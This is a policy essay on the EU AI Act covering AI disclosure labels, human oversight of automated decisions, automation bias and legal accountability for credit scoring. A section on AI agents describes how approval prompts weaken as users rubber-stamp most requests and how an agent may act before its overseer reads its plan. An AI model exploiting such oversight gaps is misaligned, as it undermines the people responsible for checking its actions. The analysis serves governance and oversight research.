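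The disclosures in the experiments also differ from those in the AI Act. They concern trust in a person who uses AI, whereas a chatbot's notice mainly affects trust in the chatbot. Article 50 wouldn't require the managing director to mention ChatGPT, because he sent the letter himself and it wasn't a public text. Article 26(11) is closer to the experiments, because it will require a university that grades students with a high-risk system, or an employer that shortlists applicants with one, to tell those students or applicants. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that some of them will trust the university or the employer less, and the shopkeeper's bank could lose trust in the same way.

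### Labels on news, and the content without labels

News publishers face the dilemma because Article 50(4) covers text on matters of public interest. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), by a team including Pablo Cesar and Abdallah El Ali, tested short and detailed AI disclosures on 40 news readers. Trust fell only with the detailed version, but readers checked sources more often with both. The short version therefore had roughly the effect the Commission hopes for, which is to make readers more careful without making them think worse of the news. The study is too small to rule out any loss of trust from a short label, and it needs to be repeated with a few thousand readers.

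A short label can mislead, however. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the label "AI-generated" on news headlines in 2024, in two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI system had written them, so it didn't help readers calibrate their trust. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. A label that distinguished between "AI wrote this" and "AI helped an editor" might do less harm, although Schilke and Reimann found that milder wordings didn't prevent a loss of trust in the people who used them.

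Labels also change what people infer from content that has none. Suppose 300 of 1,000 photographs on a social network are AI-generated. Labelling 200 of them lowers the chance that an unlabelled photograph is AI-generated from 30% to 12.5% (100 of 800). Viewers are then right to trust unlabelled photographs more, but those who assume that every unlabelled photograph is real will be fooled by the remaining 100, which probably include images made to deceive.

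The worry that AI labels make unlabelled content more believable has some support from research on false news. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without one, which they called the implied truth effect. The effect may be weaker for AI labels, since they don't warn that content is false. Still, the EU's exemption for private individuals means that many unlabelled deepfakes will circulate lawfully. China's category of suspected AI content reduces this problem, but it also wrongly casts suspicion on some real photographs.

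### When concealment pays

A graphic designer who tells her clients that she uses AI loses a fifth of their trust. If she doesn't tell them, she loses none unless somebody finds out, but Ober reports that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

Whether the designer loses less trust by concealing her use of AI therefore depends on the risk of exposure. If disclosure reduces trust by *d*, exposure reduces it by *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then she expects to lose *p × e* by staying silent, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is below *d/e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, she does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is under 50%. If exposure reduces it four times as much, the threshold is still 25%, and few clients check nearly often enough to make exposure that likely.

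Fines can change this calculation, since a large enough fine deters even when detection is rare. But authorities have to find some offenders, and Faegre Drinker notes that robust marking remains difficult, especially for text. Software that guesses whether AI wrote an unmarked text also makes mistakes, so a designer who never used AI could suffer the penalty for exposure, which is the most severe.

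The exception for public-interest text creates a better incentive. A newspaper can avoid the label if a person genuinely reviews the article and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it. Faegre Drinker reports that routine or pro forma review doesn't qualify. If readers distrust labelled articles, publishers have a commercial reason to pay for genuine review, provided that the authorities can distinguish it from cursory approval.

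### Whether a rule for everyone removes the penalty

The evidence so far suggests that requiring everyone to disclose their use of AI would not remove the penalty for disclosing it. A study in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* found the penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

But those experiments compared people who disclosed AI use with people who said nothing. If every designer who used AI had to disclose it, and nearly all did, a client could take silence to mean that a designer hadn't used AI. Designers who use AI might still lose trust compared with those who don't, but those who disclose it would no longer lose out to those who hide it. That would solve the incentive problem even if the average penalty stayed the same. Researchers could test this directly by asking clients to choose between several designers, under a rule that all of them follow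 and under one that half of them ignore.

Schilke and Reimann warn that a mandate without robust enforcement puts the burden on those who comply, so they recommend combining mandates with enforcement. They also suggest that the trust penalty may fade as AI use becomes routine, because it starts with people noticing something unusual. That is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin. They measured how typical, committed and authentic the managing director seemed without varying these impressions separately, so the experiment can't establish which one leads to which. When they analysed all three together, typicality had almost no effect of its own on trust. If people mainly object to a lack of effort, they may go on objecting long after everyone uses AI. Participants who used AI often still penalised others for using it, which also suggests that the penalty may persist.

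### The right to know

A simple answer to all these experiments is that people are entitled to know. The European Commission links the notices to personal autonomy and human dignity as well as to trust, and refers to a "right to be informed" when explaining why the exception for obvious cases must be narrow. On this view, letting a chatbot pass for a human wrongs the person it talks to, even if she enjoys the conversation and gets good advice. If she trusts it less after reading the notice, she is acting on information she was entitled to have, and the provider has no right to the trust it would have kept by hiding that information.

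This defence is strong against the complaint that notices reduce trust, and strongest for Article 26(11), because the shopkeeper can hardly ask for an explanation of the system's role under Article 86 if nobody has told her that there was a system. Reading the notice may well lower her trust in the bank, but she can still use it to ask for that explanation, so the loss of trust doesn't show whether the bank should have sent it.

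The claim that notices also protect the shopkeeper's right to choose is weaker. People who learn that they are talking to a chatbot can ask for a human or hang up. But Article 26(11) gives the shopkeeper no right to have a person assess her application without the system. She can try another bank, though that bank may use a similar system. The notice is still useful because it lets her contest a decision or complain about it, but it gives her little choice.

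A notice doesn't fulfil the right to know if people miss it or come away with a false belief. The Commission worries about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere, and Altay and Gilardi's participants drew the wrong conclusion from a label that they did notice. Researchers can test for both problems without asking about trust. For example, they could show refused applicants the bank's notice and ask them a day later whether AI played a part in the decision and whether a person did too. If most wrongly answer that a machine decided alone, the bank should rewrite the notice, even if their trust in the bank hasn't changed.

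## Human oversight

The shopkeeper can learn from a notice that an automated system was used to help decide on her loan. Human oversight goes further by having a person, here the bank's loan officer, monitor the system's scores and overrule them if he disagrees. The EU relies on this kind of oversight in both the AI Act and its data protection law, and many other governments have similar rules. Yet when researchers give people a system with known mistakes, the people usually miss many of the mistakes and also overrule correct decisions.

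### What Article 14 requires of providers

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore a final safeguard against errors that the developer's data checks and tests didn't find.

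Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that hides the score until the officer has opened the file, or specify that the bank must have a second officer look at every large refusal.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

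| Point | The overseer can | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the scores are less accurate for self-employed people, and notices if refusals suddenly double |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | He knows that he may be agreeing with scores out of habit |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | He knows whether a score of 40 is a probability or a ranking |
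| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can approve a loan despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Someone can switch off the scoring without losing the applications in progress |

Automation bias, in point (b), is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less than one otherwise would. The wording is weak because an officer can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. The whole list also concerns what the system makes possible, and a bank's staff might never use even an excellent override button supplied by the provider.

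Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, and that compliance tests will probably be complex. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but would have to show an overseer incorrect outputs to find out whether the overseer notices them.

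Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will probably make the same mistake, so the real benefit is smaller. The rule also doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm there.

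### What the bank must add

A bank officer cannot oversee an AI system effectively if his manager reprimands him for intervening. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and the article sets no minimum review time per file. It therefore leaves open whether giving the officer four minutes per file would count as necessary support.

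Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, but a bank fulfils this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. How closely a bank monitors its scoring system may therefore depend on rules that lawmakers wrote to address other risks.

Articles 14 and 26 apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Some regulated products may never be fully subject to Article 14. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and requires it to specify those cases by August 2027. The provision does not cover Article 26, so a hospital using such a product would still need competent overseers.

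The same regulation weakened the Article 4 duty from ensuring AI literacy to taking measures to support it. The recitals justify this by the burden on smaller companies, but still call literacy a "strategic priority". In compensation, the Commission must publish practical examples, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The change will matter less for high-risk systems once Article 26(2) applies, because it requires the people assigned to oversight to have the necessary competence. No such requirement covers an employee who uses an ordinary chatbot to draft contracts, so the change has more effect there.

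It is doubtful that the old wording gave much protection, because knowing about AI doesn't make people vigilant. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the bad advice from lowering the doctors' scores.

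### Data protection law and the token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

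Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can argue that it doesn't apply if an officer signs the refusal. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that such rules give institutions an incentive to add superficial human involvement. European data protection authorities had already addressed this problem in their 2018 guidance, which requires that oversight be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

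As Green also points out, if the guidance doesn't count someone who almost always agrees with the system as a meaningful overseer, staff have to disagree regularly to satisfy the law. A bank could meet that requirement by having its officers overrule one in ten scores at random, but this would make its decisions worse unless the scores were wrong more than half the time.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of a separate package on data law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize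 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions come next, so the existing wording applies for now.

### Forty-one policies and the evidence behind them

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They comprise 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they want from the human:

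| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A nominal human is enough to get round the rule, and most high-stakes public decisions already involved a human |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
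| Demand "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and what they suggest it involves rarely helps or is very hard to achieve |

His case rests on studies of what people do when they have this discretion. Some defer too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow bad advice despite clear evidence against it. Studies have found that it persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

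Other overseers override an algorithm's advice in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. Their discretion also added racial bias, because they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

A judge may have good reason to detain a defendant with a low risk score, such as a threat to a witness that the score leaves out. Green replies that people are also bad at weighing such factors against risk. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other factors, apparently without noticing. This is a good answer to the claim that discretion restores a rounded judgement, but it doesn't show that every one of the judges' departures from the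 score was wrong.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any.

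He concludes that the vast majority of the research shows people cannot perform these functions reliably. He reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He leaves room for better designs, but thinks a deeper obstacle is that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

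### A fair system and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's own research centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination, one of the main aims of oversight under Article 14. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

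The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also played a game in which they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of system. The "fair" system judged applicants by age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" system also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

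Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair system's recommendations and 477 saw the generic system's. Those given recommendations also saw how the system graded each characteristic. The researchers told the people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

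The participants did not follow either system very often, and they followed the discriminatory one as often as the fair one. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but those with a system earned no more than those without one.

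The recommendations still influenced the professionals' decisions. Those deciding without a system slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and reversed into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce the existing bias by nationality. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three conditions.

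Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The term describes how rarely people complied, but it could wrongly suggest that applicants were protected. Scepticism protects applicants only if overseers reject the right recommendations. These overseers rejected so much of the advice that they lost most of its benefit, yet they still absorbed its prejudice.

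The choices were artificial, and nobody's career depended on them. But the professionals had a reason to accept the generic banking model's discrimination, as a bank's staff might, because they were paid by results and the model was more accurate in the researchers' own checks (92% against 85%). In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly guarantees.

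### How an overseer can add errors

An overseer can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. When a system is fairly accurate, false alarms can do more damage than misses, because the system makes many more correct decisions than errors and a false alarm can lead the overseer to override a correct one. Public debate nevertheless focuses mostly on misses.

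Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. An overseer reviews all 1,000, catches 60% of the errors, and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct decisions.

- She corrects 0.6 × 50 = 30 errors and misses 20.
- She spoils 0.1 × 950 = 95 correct decisions.
- That leaves 20 + 95 = 115 errors, more than twice as many as the system made without her.

She breaks even when she wrongly overrides as many decisions as she corrects. If *f* is the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides, then 950 × *f* = 30, so *f* is about 3.2%. More generally, if the system's error rate is *e* and she catches a share *h* of the errors, she reduces total errors only if *f* is below *h × e* / (1 − *e*). Even an overseer who caught every error would reduce the total only if she wrongly overrode less than about 5.3% of the correct decisions.

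More accurate systems make the overseer's job harder. If the system got only 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the same overseer would break even at 0.6%. Whatever the system's accuracy, exactly half of her overrides are right at the break-even point. The bank can therefore check whether fewer than half of an officer's overrides are right, in which case he is adding more errors than he corrects.

Telling the reviewer to override less often is not enough, because she would also catch fewer errors. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory (the evidence of error follows a bell curve, equally wide for right and wrong decisions), a person with her ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones does best by overriding only when she is very sure. She would then catch about one error in eight. Including the correct decisions she wrongly overrides, about 47 errors would remain, barely fewer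 than the original 50.

Oversight works better when the reviewer sees fewer cases. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest using software to preselect the outputs that a person reviews. Suppose a reviewer sees only the 100 decisions about which the system is least certain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. If she still catches 60% of the errors she sees and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct decisions, she fixes 18 errors and introduces 7.

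| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviews all 1,000, wrongly overrides 10% | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Reviews all 1,000, wrongly overrides 3.2% | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Reviews the 100 least certain, wrongly overrides 10% | 18 | 7 | 39 |

Under the last arrangement, nobody reviews the 20 errors that the system made with high confidence. If most of those errors concern self-employed applicants, the shopkeeper is less protected than the average applicant, and the totals don't show this.

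The table also gives all errors equal weight. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful override, the overseer who leaves 115 errors is still worth having when 30 × *k* exceeds 95, or when *k* is above about 3.2. It may well be that high for a face recognition match that could send an innocent person to jail, but it probably isn't for a routine loan.

### Where oversight has worked

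People can improve on a system's decisions when they have information it lacks. A loan officer who knows about a lost payment, for example, may judge that applicant's file better than the system does, but the advantage is limited to that file. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that humans and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But where humans alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to outperform both.

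The most encouraging field evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In one group, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0). False alarms hardly rose, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

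This is a success for people and AI working together, but it is only indirect evidence for oversight. The trial compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it. No group had the AI decide alone, so nobody knows how many of its errors the radiologists caught or how many they added. The conditions were also unusually good. The readers were specialists, and the system sent the riskiest scans to two of them. Further tests soon showed whether a suspicious scan was cancer, whereas the loan officer gets no such feedback on the people he turns away.

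Even good oversight may weaken the skills it depends on. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, an officer who has relied on scores for five years will be worse at checking them than he was in his first week.

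### Overseeing AI agents

Overseeing an AI agent means reviewing many actions rather than a single decision. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an hour, and a person who must approve each one soon stops reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. These users were not necessarily careless, since most commands are harmless, but such a high rate makes an approval weak evidence that anyone checked the command.

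Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. In the EU expert group's terms, they had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. This may be a better use of their attention, but Anthropic didn't measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments, so its findings don't establish that these users caught more mistakes.

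Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, but agents will also be used for high-risk work. Article 14(4)(e) will then be hard to satisfy, because it requires a way to halt the system "in a safe state". A scoring system can stop between two applicants without doing further harm, but an agent that stops after sending half of a batch of payments may leave problems to fix. Those payments may also have gone out before its overseer had started reading its plan. Limits on what an agent can do without permission, such as a cap on payments, don't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

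### What an overseer needs

Drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the aim of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Their argument is conceptual, so a bank can use the conditions to decide what to look for but not to predict how many errors its officers will catch.

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail at the bank | Nearest provision in the AI Act |
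|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the system's operation or its effects | Head office reverses every override | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority" in Article 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | He knows enough about the situation, the risks and his options | Nobody has told him about the errors with self-employed applicants | Article 14(4)(a) to (c); "competence" and "training" in Article 26(2) |
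| Self-control | He can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | He is on his ninetieth file of the day | Partly "support" in Article 26(2) |
| Fitting intentions | He wants to reduce the risks | His bonus depends on how many files he closes | None |

How much of each is enough depends on the setting. Someone who watches a factory robot needs a stop button within reach. Someone who oversees a university admissions tool may only need to be able to ignore a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

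The missing entry in the last row matters because the officer uses the scores to make good loans for the bank and is also supposed to protect applicants from those scores. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict for a recruiter who could correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper. The professionals in the Commission's experiment resolved such conflicts in their employer's favour. A bank could give the job of protecting applicants to someone whose pay doesn't depend on lending, but Article 26 doesn't require it to.

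Overseers' intentions also depend on how their job is designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from work design research to the four conditions, and argues that people are more likely to want to oversee well if the role is motivating and their contribution feels meaningful. An officer who approves 300 scores a week and never learns what became of them has little reason to find the work meaningful.

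Making overseers answer for their decisions may keep them attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may not override the system when they can't explain their doubts. Also asking them for reasons in a random sample of cases where they accept the system's output would remove part of the incentive to avoid overrides.

Another promising change is to have the officer reach a provisional decision before seeing the score. People who see the score first anchor on it and then notice the evidence that agrees with it. Green and Sterz et al. both cite experiments in which making people think first improved their use of a system's advice, although they liked the system less. Deciding first would also use up much of the time the bank bought the system to save.

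### When the human reassures more than he protects

Policymakers hope that the presence of a human will make the public trust AI more, and it probably does. In 2021, Naomi Aoki tested this in an online experiment in Japan about using AI to draw up nursing care plans. People trusted the arrangement more when they were told that humans would remain in the decision loop than when they were told that AI would decide alone. The promise of human involvement raised trust even though participants read only a description and saw no record of how well the humans did their part.

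People react similarly when they have control themselves. In a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference how much they could adjust them.

In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024), 292 participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time overall, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it when they could monitor and adjust its predictions than when they could not. But they were less likely to intervene in the least accurate predictions, and their final decisions were less accurate than the algorithm's unadjusted predictions. The Commission measures success by uptake, so by its standard this oversight was an improvement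 despite the loss of accuracy.

The shopkeeper is in a worse position than these participants, who were deciding for themselves, because she depends on somebody else's vigilance. If the bank's letter says that an experienced member of staff reviewed her application, she may assume the refusal is sound and not contest it. The letter's statement would be true even if the officer had agreed with the score after ten seconds, but it would then produce overtrust, as a reassuring label does.

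Green sees the same thing happening to whole institutions. A government that is unwilling to let an algorithm decide alone will adopt it once a human approves its results, even if that person catches few of the errors. The reviewer may then take the blame. Green would require agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

A bank could collect such evidence fairly cheaply. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags to test whether screeners notice them. A bank could similarly slip old applications with known outcomes into the officer's queue, some with deliberately wrong scores and some with correct ones, and count how many wrong scores he catches and how many correct ones he flags by mistake. It would need to keep the test files separate from those of real customers, and it would learn only about applicants who had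 once received a loan. Even so, the results would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

A poor result would still leave some reasons to keep a human. The shopkeeper may want to explain that her income fell because she closed for the refit, which the scoring system has no field for. Green accepts that treating individuals justly requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. These reasons support having someone who listens to her and has the time and authority to change the decision, rather than an officer who silently approves scores.

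## Accountability

A loan officer with the time and authority to change a decision can help one applicant, but he can't make the bank answer for refusals he never noticed, or the developer for a system that misjudges self-employed applicants. Holding them accountable requires someone outside both companies who can demand an explanation and act on it. The AI Act gives public authorities strong powers to do this, but gives very little power to the people harmed by bad decisions.

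### What counts as accountability

Accountability is a popular word with a vague meaning. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor, such as a company or an official, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

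Some scholars define accountability as explanation and debate, without requiring consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences needn't be formal, and the forum hearing the account needn't impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but still secure redress, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can itself be a penalty.

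The definition excludes much of what companies call accountability. A bank that publishes a report on its scoring system is transparent, but no one is required to read the report or respond to it. If the bank consults customers before it buys the system, they take part in the decision, but no one has yet judged the results of that decision.

### The AI Act against the checklist

The AI Act's duties cover most of Bovens's steps. The table uses the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces and adds a row for redress, which Bovens treats as one possible consequence.

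| Step | Main provisions | Coverage for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the actor | Quality management (17), registration (49) | Good for the developer, weaker for a private bank |
| Record its conduct | Logs (12, 19, 26) | Good, but with few rules on content |
| Make it explain itself | Impact assessment (27), incident reports (73) | Good if somebody notices the problem |
| Let a forum ask questions | Access to documents, data and source code (74, 77) | Strong |
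| Let the forum judge | Orders to correct or withdraw a system (79, 82) | Strong |
| Impose consequences | Fines (99) | Strong, with gaps |
| Put things right for the person harmed | Complaints (85), explanations (86) | Thin |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what went wrong. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and banks keep theirs with the records that financial services law requires. But the Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. A credit-scoring log need not show how long the loan officer had the file open or whether he disagreed with the score, though an investigator would want to know both.

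Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for testing, data management and incident reporting, and a framework that sets out which managers and staff are responsible for what. Companies seem to need this. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on faith. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, so these figures don't show how common the problems are.

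Article 27 requires the bank to write its own fundamental rights impact assessment, covering what might go wrong, how staff will oversee the scores and how people can complain. The bank must complete it before first using the system, but needn't publish it, consult applicants or wait for the authority's approval. Since the 2026 amendment, the bank can also reuse relevant parts of its assessment under data protection law. This saves work, but makes it easier to file the assessment without thinking about the risks afresh.

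The EU database lists the developer's system, but only public authorities and those acting for them must register that they use it. The shopkeeper therefore can't look up which banks score their customers with the system.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a scoring system could therefore be reportable. The normal time limit is 15 days, reduced to ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the limit runs only from when the provider or the bank becomes aware of the incident, which may never happen if the bank doesn't compare its refusals across groups.

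Once a case reaches the market surveillance authority, the authority can demand the documentation and the training and test data, and the source code if those prove insufficient. It can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, even one that complies with the Act but endangers people's rights. For a bank, this authority is normally the financial supervisor, unless the member state chooses another. Financial supervisors understand lending, but they may be more used to checking whether a bank lends too freely than whether it refuses people unfairly. Equality bodies can also request documents and tests of a system, but since the amendment they have to go through the market surveillance authority.

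Breaking most of these duties carries the same maximum fine as breaking Article 50, €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 99(4), which sets this maximum, doesn't list Article 27 or Article 86, the right to an explanation. Member states must still provide penalties for every infringement, so a bank that ignores the shopkeeper's request may face a national fine, but the Act doesn't set the amount. Under the amendment, any infringement can attract the full fine if the Commission's AI Office supervises the system directly. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National supervisors generally remain responsible for financial institutions' own systems.

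### What the person harmed can obtain

Suppose the shopkeeper learns that the bank's system is wrong about a quarter of self-employed borrowers. Article 85 lets her complain to the authority, which must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance. The Act doesn't oblige it to decide her case, answer her by a set date or order the bank to reconsider her application. Under data protection law, by contrast, the data protection authority must tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

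If a bank wrongly refuses an applicant and her complaint leads to a fine, the money goes to public funds. She might benefit indirectly, because the authority setting the fine must consider what the bank has done to reduce the harm to affected people. This gives a bank under investigation a reason to reopen the applications it wrongly refused, but she can't force it to do so.

Article 110 of the AI Act lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. That could help people who were refused a mortgage or a car loan, because a single claim is rarely worth a lawyer's time. It probably doesn't help a shopkeeper who was refused a business loan, because she isn't a consumer in the legal sense.

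To get compensation, she would have to sue under other law, such as data protection law, discrimination law or the national rules on fault. She would usually need to prove that the bank or the developer did something wrong and that this caused her loss, using evidence that they hold. EU discrimination law does not protect people on the basis of being self-employed, so for a discrimination claim she would need to show that the errors disproportionately affected, say, women or an ethnic minority.

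The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for claimants to prove their cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that this breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

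The directive's withdrawal left a gap, but the directive might not have helped the shopkeeper. Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision when the AI system had only supplied advice. The rationale was that such harm is no harder to trace than any other. The bank could have cited the officer's signature as evidence that a human made the decision. But the rationale is weak when the officer follows nearly every score, because the real cause of the refusal is then inside the system.

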